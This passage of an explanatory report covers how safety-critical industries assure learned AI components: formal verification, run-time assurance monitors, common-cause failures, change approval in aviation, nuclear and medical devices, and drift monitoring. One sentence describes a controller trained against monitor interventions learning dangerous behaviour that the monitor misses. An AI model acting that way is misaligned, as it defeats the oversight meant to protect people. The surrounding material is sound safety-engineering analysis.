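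ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to formal verification because each network has five inputs with a physical meaning, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation by setting limits on distance, angle and speed. Even so, they got one property wrong, a rule that the networks should never rank "clear of conflict" worst. When 35 networks broke it, the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

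A true property can also be weak evidence of safety. The proof about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. Two aircraft at the same height would be less than a second from collision, too late for a turn to help. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but showing that the system's advice prevents collisions would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

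Researchers usually prove that an image network is locally robust rather than correct, because nobody can formally define what a runway looks like. Local robustness means that every image within a small distance of a chosen one gets the same label. If the network mislabels the chosen image, the proof shows only that nearby images get the same wrong label.

The taxiing benchmark connects the controller to a second network that generates camera images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two features of the surroundings. Engineers can then state the property in terms of where the aircraft is instead of pixels, and the verifier has only four inputs to handle. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover wet taxiways if the generator's training pictures included none.

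In another benchmark, researchers applied a similar approach to language. They turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, generated paraphrases of each sentence, and drew the smallest box that contained each group. The winning program proved that a small classifier gave the right answer throughout 418 of these boxes and found wrong answers in the other 662. The boxes may contain points that match no real sentence and may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated.

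### Reusing a proof after an update

A proof applies to one set of parameters. When developers retrain an ACAS Xu network to correct a fault, all the earlier proofs about that network no longer apply, including those for properties they did not intend to affect.

Much of the work in a proof goes into finding useful case splits. Reluplex made about 1.5 million of them for the first ACAS Xu property. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a way to start from the old proof's splits when verifying the updated network. In the sensor example, if retraining changes the final weights from 1 to 1.1, the same two cases immediately give a new bound of 1.1. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies a related idea to Reluplex by checking whether the old proof still works with the new weights. This was usually faster than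 starting again when the weights had not changed much.

Engineers can also prove a property for many possible updates in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes giving each weight a range instead of a single value. If each of the six weights in the sensor network may change by up to 5%, the largest possible output is 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10, which is still below 1.5. The property would hold even if every weight changed by up to 22%, so engineers could accept any update within that range without a new proof of this property.

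Wider ranges cover more updates but loosen the bounds. The uncertainty also grows from layer to layer, so a deep network usually tolerates much smaller changes. Still, these methods restore part of the conventional change impact analysis that is lost with retraining, because developers can list which of the network's proven properties still hold.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to whole AI systems, including very capable ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

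For collision avoidance, the world model would describe how aircraft turn, how an intruder might manoeuvre and how large the sensor errors could be. The specification might require the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. A proof that the networks meet this specification under the world model would be much closer to what a regulator wants than a proof about an advisory score.

The obvious objection is that nobody can prove the world model matches the world. The tsunami height assumed at Fukushima was such a mismatch, and rigour in the later steps could not have corrected it. If engineers are 99.9% sure their model is right, a proof within it cannot by itself justify more than 99.9% confidence in the result, even if the proven risk is one in a billion.

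The proposal has some answers to this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not require a complete model of the world, only one that includes every effect relevant to the specification. The model should be conservative where possible. For example, engineers need not predict what an intruding aircraft will do if they allow for every turn it could physically make. They can also use several world models so the guarantee does not depend on a single one. Defenders can add that regulators already accept analyses based on models, such as those of postulated reactor accidents, and that outsiders can at least see and test a written model's assumptions.

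These replies are convincing for machines whose surroundings obey known physical limits, but much weaker for a general-purpose AI that acts mainly through people. Nothing like a maximum turn rate limits what somebody might do after reading a chatbot's answer. If the verifier's model of the surroundings allows every possible human reaction, the verifier can prove almost nothing, and if it allows only some, any proof of safety depends on an unproven assumption about human behaviour.

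### Cheaper proofs about ordinary software

Formally verifying ordinary software used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

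People do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, because a small verified program can check each one and reject any that is invalid (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). The guarantees are still limited to 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a modelled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The model of the processor and operating system is also a world model, but an easier one to get right, because people designed both and can consult their specifications.

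For a learned component, easier proofs help most with the conventional code around it. Developers could prove that the program running the network never crashes or reads the wrong part of memory, and could verify a simple monitor that overrides the network. AI can also help people write better verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. It gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition.

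"The program does not crash" is a useful property for almost any software, and it can be stated without knowing anything about runways. But a network can mistake a taxiway for a runway without the software crashing or misusing memory. Faster proofs may let developers repeat a proof after every update, provided the network is small enough to verify at all. They do not supply the missing definition of a runway or make an old proof apply to new parameters.

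## Protecting against the model's failures with simpler systems

When engineers cannot show that a learned component will always work correctly, they can build the system around it so that its mistakes do no harm. Nuclear regulators favour this approach, and aircraft engineers call their version run-time assurance. It avoids the problem of defining a runway, because protective equipment only has to detect danger and respond in time, not find the right answer.

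### Simple layers around a complex component

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC start from ordinary engineering standards, which call for technology to be as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse how it fails. For some jobs this means not using AI, and for others it means pairing the AI with the simplest technology that can stop an unforeseen failure from causing harm.

Their other principles concern how the protective layers relate to one another. Redundancy means having several devices for the same task, such as the four channels of a reactor protection system. Diversity means that the devices work in different ways, and separation means that one fire or power fault cannot affect them all. Redundancy alone gives little protection against software faults, because identical copies share the same mistakes. Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating reactor, therefore has one computer-based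 protection system and another that uses no software. The regulators expect the same principles to apply to AI, so that safety never depends wholly on one element, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

The regulators also suggest using conventional equipment to limit an AI component's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model adjusts a coolant valve to save pumping power, and a mechanical stop prevents the valve from closing below 40% open. If engineers can show that the plant is safe at every opening from 40% to 100%, however often the valve moves, the model cannot cause a hazard through that valve. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR, points out that a random number generator operating between the same limits would be just as safe. To justify using the model under the British duty to reduce risk, the operator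 would also have to show that it is preferable to a conventional controller.

The amount of protection depends on the regulators' two scales for grading AI, which together give a chart with four regions:

| | Failure has little effect on safety | Failure could seriously affect safety |
|---|---|---|
| **People can check the output before anyone acts on it** | Most freedom to deploy | Thorough checking of every output, for example when AI helps to design or maintain safety systems |
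| **The AI acts with little or no checking** | Regular maintenance of the model, because people have less time to correct it | Either the AI must work or sturdier systems must limit its failures, for example when AI optimises control and protection |

The regulators attach no numbers to the chart. A tool's position on the chart can also change without anyone modifying the tool. If the tool's advice is usually right, operators may stop checking it, and the regulators warn that a complacent operator is no longer an effective backup. The tool then has more autonomy than its safety case describes.

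### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when the system nears an unsafe state. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to control researchers who proposed a "simplex architecture" in 1998. The paper describes the draft second edition of a standard from ASTM, an American standards body. The published version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance during design.

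The architecture has four trusted parts. An input manager checks the sensor data. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft, the controller's commands or both. When the monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch disconnects the controller and connects a recovery function, a backup that keeps the aircraft safe but may fly it less well.

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay above a certain minimum height. The recovery function is a full-power climb, which accelerates the drone upwards at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor and switch take one second to act, and in that second the controller might accelerate the drone downwards at the same rate. The height sensor may also read 5 metres too high. If the drone is descending at v metres per second, it needs this much room, in metres:

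- lost before the switch acts: v + 2.5
- lost while the recovery function stops the descent: (v + 5)²/10
- allowance for sensor error: 5
- total: (v + 10)²/10

The monitor must therefore trigger 10 metres above the minimum when the drone is level, 40 metres above it when the drone is descending at 10 metres per second, and 90 metres above it at 20 metres per second.

This calculation does not use the controller's parameters, so developers can retrain the network every week without changing the trigger heights. But the heights do depend on the drone's performance. If a heavy load halves the climb acceleration, the drone needs 62.5 metres when descending at 10 metres per second, and a monitor set to 40 metres will act too late.

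Nagarajan and colleagues give two conditions that must hold at every point where the controller will operate. A monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery, and a recovery function must be able to keep the system safe from that point on. Designers close any gap by adding monitors or recovery functions, or by forbidding operation at that point. For example, if the drone's height sensor works only up to 100 metres above the minimum height, the monitor cannot protect descents faster than about 21 metres per second, so the designers need a better sensor or a speed limit.

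The monitor, switch and recovery function need the assurance level that the safety assessment sets for the controller's task. If the task is level A, all three must be level A. The hardest assurance work therefore shifts from the network, which nobody can trace, to a few simpler programs that engineers can.

This protection also restricts the controller. If the minimum height is ground level, the drone cannot land, because the monitor will treat every landing as a dangerous descent. Its designers would need a separately approved landing function, or another monitor that can distinguish a good landing from a crash.

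The draft standard's examples include Auto-GCAS, a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. It responds to the aircraft's path towards the terrain, so it works whether the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. This is good evidence that a monitor and recovery function can work in service. However, Auto-GCAS protects against the failures of human pilots, who rarely need rescuing, and a learned controller might need rescuing much more often.

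### When the controller and its protection fail together

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim as an architecture in which a learned component may still behave unexpectedly without affecting safety. The protection therefore has to work when the unexpected behavior occurs.

Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous demand, one that would cause an accident if nothing intervened, once in 1,000 hours. The protection fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the accident rate is:

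1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

Engineers could test the model and the simpler system separately. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a dangerous demand would support a limit of one such demand per 1,000 hours, and 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support a limit of one failure per 10,000 demands. Testing the whole system directly would take 30 million hours without an accident to support the combined limit of one accident per 10 million hours.

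Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous demands have a cause that also disables the protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The protection always fails for that 1%, and fails once in 10,000 times for the rest:

1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/10,000) = about 1 in 99,000 hours

| Dangerous demands that share a cause with failure of the protection | Accident rate | Compared with independence |
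|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million hours | – |
| 0.01% | 1 in 5 million hours | 2 times worse |
| 0.1% | 1 in 910,000 hours | 11 times worse |
| 1% | 1 in 99,000 hours | About 100 times worse |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 hours | About 1,000 times worse |

A 1% overlap raises the accident rate from aviation's limit for a hazardous failure condition to roughly its limit for a major one. Making the protection more reliable hardly helps. If it failed only once in 100,000 demands, the accident rate would fall from 1 in 99,000 hours to 1 in 99,900. Engineers would do much better to remove shared causes or to make the controller's dangerous demands less frequent.

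A shared sensor is the most obvious reason the controller and monitor might fail together. If ice makes the drone's height sensor read 50 metres too high, the controller may fly too low and the monitor will not react. The two may also rely on the same faulty map, or developers may have tested both in the same flawed simulator. Training can also cause joint failures if developers penalise the controller in simulation whenever the monitor intervenes, because the controller may learn dangerous behaviour that the monitor misses instead of learning to fly safely.

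As with separately written versions of a program, engineers cannot realistically establish independence by testing. Showing that the overlap is at most 0.01% would take about 30,000 real dangerous demands without a joint failure, or 30 million hours of operation, which is exactly as long as the direct test they were trying to avoid. They have to base their argument for independence on the design, for example on the monitor having its own sensors and power supply and being built by a different team.

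### The conditions for containment

Independent protection can contain a model, whatever the model learns, if instruments can measure how close the system is to an unsafe state, a safe state exists, and there is time to reach it. Even a system that kept learning in operation could then be acceptable. Adelard would limit continuous learning to uses where the rest of the system can tolerate any future behaviour of the AI.

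#### Measuring danger

Many of the mistakes that learned models make do not show up in quantities that are easy to measure, such as height and pressure. If a vision system mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the aircraft's speed and rate of descent may look normal.

Adelard describes three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks whether the inputs lie within the operating domain, which is simple for a temperature but hard for the lighting in a photograph. Developers can train a detector for unusual images, but it depends on the same training data as the model, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily. A health monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the model, such as a low confidence score, though Adelard warns against treating these scores as probabilities. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed limits and is the easiest to verify, provided that somebody can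 state those limits.

If no simple monitor can detect the danger, designers may use a second learned model. They then have to assure that model too, with the same difficulties of testing, tracing and proof. They could also check the vision system against satellite navigation, but the better the satellite system is at finding the runway, the less the aircraft needs the camera.

A conventional check is more useful where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model might propose a thousand designs for a component, and engineers could test each with an established physics program. The model could still be useful if 999 of the designs were bad, as long as the program reliably rejected them.

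#### A safe state

A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its recovery function has to keep flying it until it lands. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then knocked out the power needed to cool them.

If the system has no safe state to stop in, designers need a backup that can take over the task for as long as necessary. Adelard thinks a conventional backup is unlikely to be possible for much of what AI does, so control will probably pass to a person. That person may have been watching a reliable machine for months and may have only seconds to understand what has gone wrong. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise designers to plan how to identify when intervention is needed, how the handover will work, and when the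 AI may take control again.

#### Enough time

A robot arm moving at one metre per second towards the wall of a glove box five centimetres away will hit it in a twentieth of a second. If the monitor and brakes need a tenth of a second to stop the arm, they cannot prevent the collision. The designers can slow the arm, keep it further from the wall or make it too weak to break through. Each change restores containment but makes the robot less useful.

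The monitor can also be so restrictive that the controller cannot do its job. Adelard recommends that a system operate only where it is both safe and effective, but notes that engineers may not be able to determine where a learned model stops being effective. If they relax the monitor's limits to improve performance, safety again depends partly on the model behaving well, and they need the evidence about it that containment was meant to make unnecessary.

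### How nuclear guidance and trial cases apply the approach

The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute, an American research contractor, to find out where its rules do not fit AI. According to the NRC, the resulting report of October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient. But the report also identified 71 guides with potential gaps, which Nuclear Engineering International lists in eight groups:

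- guides that assume a person will carry out an action
- guides on specialised calculations, with too little advice on judging calculations made by AI
- programmes of tests before a plant starts up, which may leave out AI
- requirements to keep control rooms habitable, which may need a different focus if a plant runs itself
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, the largest group
- safety software, where the guides are adequate but may need additions
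- radiation protection work that only certified professionals may do
- training and the design of equipment for human operators

A claim that a protection system fails only once in 10,000 demands depends on regular tests that find broken parts. If an AI system both ran the plant and tested its protection system, a single fault in the AI could create a dangerous demand on the protection system and hide that it was broken.

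Most NRC regulations state what must be done without specifying who or what must do it, so they seldom prohibit AI. Exceptions include the rules for modelling emergency core cooling, which require physics-based models. "Generally sufficient" therefore means mainly that the rules usually allow AI. An applicant still has little guidance on how to show that a particular AI system is safe enough. The institute recommended fail-safe designs that identify unfamiliar inputs and anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading. Adelard's doubts about detectors for unusual data apply to identifying unfamiliar inputs.

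The NRC is unlikely to write new rules soon. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) reports that a staff group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. New rulemaking and relying on industry standards for AI were among the least preferred. The preferred options include a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI and an internal guide for staff.

In an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators, operators and technology specialists drew up a mock safety case for an imaginary plant that uses AI to look for anomalies in its live data. They concluded that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough where the safety consequences are high, and that defence in depth remains essential, according to the agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*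 (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that they suggested keeping the AI within the conditions it was trained on and checking its output against fixed rules or physics models.

If such a tool only adds warnings and the existing alarms stay in place, a missed anomaly leaves the plant no worse protected than before. The group also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for that use. The caution makes sense because running closer to the limits leaves the protection less time to act. The exercise tested the argument for containment but did not test the equipment.

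The nuclear industry has little operating experience with machine learning. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) notes that researchers have worked on machine learning for nuclear plants for decades, but that putting it into operation is not straightforward. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) finds few operational uses, particularly in support of safety functions. In the sandboxing project, British regulators and companies worked through proposed uses in detail and found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation.

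In one proposal, AI examines X-ray images of welds. The target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. Radiographers would review every image in which the AI found such a defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. If the AI misses one defect in ten and the radiographers recheck one cleared image in twenty, they will see only a twentieth of the missed defects, and 9.5% of all defects will still get through. Because the human check protects well against false alarms but only weakly against misses, the safety case has to rely on other layers to deal with missed defects.

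Another proposal uses AI to pick out particular items of nuclear waste, which it currently detects about 80% of the time. A gamma detector that uses no AI then checks the radioactivity of the picked items. This is real diversity, since the detector measures radiation rather than appearance. But the value of the check depends on which items the AI removes. If it removes mildly radioactive items from waste bound for expensive storage, a missed item only takes up space. If it removes the more radioactive items from low-level waste, missed items stay there undetected unless the operator also uses the gamma detector on the waste the AI left behind.

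## Approving updates and watching them in service

A learned component will need updates even with independent protection around it, because developers find faults in it and the conditions of use change. Aviation and nuclear regulators let the maker or operator handle some changes alone and require prior approval for others, so they do not repeat the whole approval for every change. They rely on reports from service to reveal mistakes.

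### Major and minor changes to an aircraft

Under Part 21, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer may approve a minor change using a method the FAA has already accepted, without first sending the agency its data. For a major change, the manufacturer must show the FAA that the altered aircraft meets the rules.

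Standards also tighten over the decades, so the FAA has to decide which version applies to a modified aircraft. If it judges a major change "significant", the parts affected must normally meet current standards. Otherwise the manufacturer can usually keep to older ones. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

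Engineers use a change impact analysis to decide whether a software change is minor or major. Correcting a spelling mistake on a maintenance screen is minor, while changing the conditions under which the autopilot disconnects is probably major. A retrained model has no altered lines to trace, so engineers have to judge the change by comparing how the two versions behave. The FAA wants assurance methods for learned AI to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, but it has not yet settled what those strategies are. The wording suggests that it does not want developers to repeat all their work for each revision.

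### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a change to an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and the agency approved it in March 2017 under an amended type certificate. The new model's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

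In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as a major failure condition.

Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. The tail has less effect when the aircraft flies slowly, so in early 2016 Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. It also removed the g-force condition, which slow flight would not have met. From then on, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set off MCAS shortly after take-off.

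Boeing's engineers judged that the earlier classification still held. Their simulator tests had not reproduced the combined effects of a faulty sensor, which included a shaking control column, false speed and altitude warnings, and MCAS starting again after each correction by the pilots. The engineers assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have stopped it from relying on one sensor.

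The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change, although some of the agency's flight-test staff had. The FAA had also delegated much of the review to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The crashes of a Lion Air MAX in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019 killed 346 people.

The rules on changes already had a category for what Boeing had done. People put the change in the wrong category because they misjudged its effect, even though it consisted largely of one changed number and one deleted condition, both easy to trace. A December 2020 law now requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can command the flight controls without the pilot, including how those systems can fail.

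Retraining a learned controller could lead it to issue larger commands without anyone having decided to allow them. Designers can guard against this by setting limits outside the model, like the mechanical stop on a coolant valve. Developers could then treat any change to the limits, the sensors or the conditions under which the controller acts as a major change, and treat retraining within those limits more leniently.

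### Eight tests for a change to a reactor

An American reactor operator applies a more detailed set of tests. According to eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, the operator may change the plant without a licence amendment if the technical specifications in its licence stay the same and the change would not:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, or in its consequences
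- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions, or in the consequences of a malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the methods of calculation used in the plant's safety analysis

The first three items contain two tests each. The operator must write down why a change passes all eight tests, keep that evaluation until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If the operator retrained a model every week, one report might cover 104 evaluations.

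Suppose the model that adjusts the coolant valve is retrained. If the mechanical stop is still in place, the new version cannot produce a new result through that valve, so the operator could reuse most of its earlier written evaluation. Without the stop, the operator would have to show that the retrained model cannot malfunction in a way that nobody has analysed. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that AI failures may arise and spread in unexpected ways, so this would be very hard to show.

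The rule does not define "minimal". The NRC's staff proposed to treat an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it was no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit. In a 1999 letter, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety found too little justification for this figure and asked for a clearer account of how incremental changes would be managed. But the industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed uses the 10% figure.

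The committee's concern matters more when changes are frequent. Suppose the calculated dose from an accident is 5 rem and the limit is 25. One change may add a tenth of the gap, or 2 rem. The rule counts changes already made as part of the plant's safety analysis, so the next evaluation starts from 7 rem and allows another 1.8. If every change used its full allowance, the dose would reach 18 rem after ten changes and 24.9 after a year of weekly ones. The dose would stay below the limit, but almost the whole margin would disappear without a licence amendment. An operator who updates often needs a cap on the total change since the last full review as well as on each step.

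#### The NRC's proposed revision

In July 2026 the NRC proposed changing two of these tests and keeping the other six. Under *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an operator could show that an increase in accident frequency or malfunctions is minimal by calculating the change in the frequency of core damage and of large early releases. The operator would also have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

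This calculation needs a failure probability for the changed component, which nobody can supply for AI. An operator could avoid the problem by assuming that the model always fails. No later version could then make the result worse by failing more often. If this assumption raised the core damage frequency from 2 to 2.05 per 100,000 years, the increase would be one in two million per year. NRC guidance on plant changes treats any increase below one in a million per year as very small. The assumption has to cover misleading output as well as no output, because operators may notice a dead instrument sooner than a slightly wrong one.

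The other proposal concerns the computer models that engineers use in safety analyses. An operator now generally needs approval to replace a method unless the NRC has already approved the new one for that purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the operator's programme for checking its models and measuring their uncertainty, and the operator could then change a method that passed those checks. The agency says one generic programme would not be enough, so it would approve a programme for each method.

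A learned model that predicts fuel temperatures in a safety analysis might benefit from this route, but one that moves a valve would not. The proposal was not yet final in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same executive order.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

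The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving updates to learned products in advance. It regulates medical devices, including software that reads medical images. Normally, a maker needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

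FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. The method for developing, validating and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The FDA issued the guidance as a draft in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the final version was largely consistent with the draft, and a separate draft of August 2024 extends such plans to devices without AI. The FDA reissued the AI guidance in August 2025, and that version is current. It covers all three main routes to the American market and describes when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

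#### A device that reads chest X-rays

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays, so that a radiologist looks at those images first. Its plan permits the company to retrain the software on new images to find more cases, but not to add another disease or extend the software to children, because either would change what the device is for.

The company's method commits it to collecting images from at least five hospitals and keeping the test images away from the training team. A new version must not detect significantly fewer collapsed lungs than the old one, and detection must not fall by more than two percentage points in any listed group of patients or type of X-ray machine. The impact assessment describes the likely harms, such as more false alarms that delay the reading of other urgent images, and the test that would reveal each one. It also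 covers the possible combined effects of several updates.

The company retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung:

| | Images | Found by old version | Newly found | Newly missed | Found by new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machines | 800 | 740 | 36 | 8 | 768 | +3.5 points |
| Portable machines | 200 | 180 | 4 | 12 | 172 | −4 points |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 40 | 20 | 940 | +2 points |

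The overall gain is probably real, since its lower 95% confidence limit is about 0.7 points. But the new version misses more cases on images from portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to move. It therefore fails the plan's test, and the company is not allowed to release it. The company can try again, but it has to go back to the FDA if it wants to drop the test.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 bad versions with fresh test images each time, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same images does not solve this, because the developers gradually learn what works on those images. A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts or makes the test stricter with each one.

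#### How far the approach has spread

The FDA authorised an early plan in 2020, for software that guides users through a heart ultrasound. By mid-2025 its public list had more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had a plan. The guidance allows for automatic updates and for versions that differ between hospitals, but the FDA is not known to have authorised a device that keeps learning by itself while in use.

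Such plans suit medical imaging because testing on a thousand labelled images can detect a change in performance of a few percentage points. They would be less useful for a component that must fail too rarely for any practical test to detect a change. An aviation version would work best for components at the lower assurance levels or those backed by independent protection. The nuclear regulators' joint paper already mentions a "pre-determined change control and notification process" for AI that acts with little checking but could do little harm.

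### Changes and feedback loops under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The Act allows for learning in operation more explicitly than EASA does. It is less demanding than the FDA's procedure in one respect, because providers of many high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves.

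The Act also requires providers of such systems to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose the X-ray software misses ten of every hundred collapsed lungs, and a busy hospital records unflagged images as healthy without a careful reading. If the company retrains on those records, it trains the model to classify the missed cases as healthy. The next version will probably miss such cases with more confidence, and its accuracy will look better than it is when measured against the hospital's records. To prevent this, radiologists can read a random sample of unflagged images without seeing the software's output.

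These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed amendments that year, under which the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply directly to civil aviation, which EASA's proposed rules would cover instead.

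### Detecting drift

A model can become less reliable even if nobody updates it. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, where the original data no longer represent what the model meets in operation, from model drift, where the model no longer represents what it is meant to describe. They recommend automated monitoring for both.

Engineers can detect data drift without knowing whether the model's answers are right. Suppose the runway images used in training had an average brightness of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. In one week, images from 400 landings average 104. If conditions were the same as in training, the average of 400 independent images would usually fall within about two points of 100, so the conditions have almost certainly changed. Perhaps it is summer, or the airline has started flying to a desert airport.

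A detected shift does not show whether the model is making more mistakes. It may be harmless, and a dangerous shift, such as worn markings at a single airport, may barely move the average. If engineers track 100 properties and set each alarm to go off by chance in 5% of weeks, they will get about five false alarms a week.

Model drift is harder to detect because the inputs can look the same. Suppose a model estimates the wear on a pump bearing from its vibration, and the operator then changes the lubricant. The same vibration may now accompany twice as much wear. Engineers will find out only when they open some pumps and compare the actual wear with the predictions, so a monitoring plan has to include inspections of pumps that the model predicts are healthy.

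Under the FAA's approach, in-service monitoring of learned AI is part of the aircraft's ordinary programme for continued operational safety. If the environment drifts outside the range the developer considered, the manufacturer deals with it through that programme, as it would for a conventional system. Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it needs approval too because, as the nuclear regulators point out, it can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its latest data.

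### How long a doubled failure rate stays hidden

Engineers can also count failures directly. Suppose a fleet has run long enough that ten failures would be expected at the old rate, and the engineers raise an alarm at 16 or more. Random variation will cause a false alarm about 5% of the time if the rate has not changed, and the engineers will raise the alarm about 84% of the time if it has doubled.

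The waiting time depends on how rare the failure is. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

| Failure rate before it doubles | Flight hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 10,000 | About 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (limit for a major condition) | 1 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours (limit for a hazardous condition) | 100 million | 33 years |
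| 1 in a billion hours (limit for a catastrophic condition) | 10 billion | 3,300 years |

A larger change in the failure rate shows up sooner, and investigators may recognise a new kind of fault from a single accident. But a fleet could fly for its whole life with twice the rate of serious failures without anyone being able to demonstrate the increase by counting them.

Airlines watch for precursors, events that are more common than accidents and sometimes lead to them, such as approaches flown too fast. For a learned controller with run-time assurance, interventions by the safety monitor are a natural precursor to track. If they normally occur once in 1,000 hours, a doubling shows up in about a day. But precursors can mislead after an update, because a retrained controller might trigger the monitor half as often while producing more of the dangerous situations that the monitor cannot detect.

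### Reporting and investigating incidents

One company's monitoring helps others only if somebody reports the results. In the EU, pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and other aviation staff must report specified safety occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the authority. If the organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days. In the United States, a manufacturer must report certain defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. Nuclear deadlines can be shorter still. An American plant must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency.

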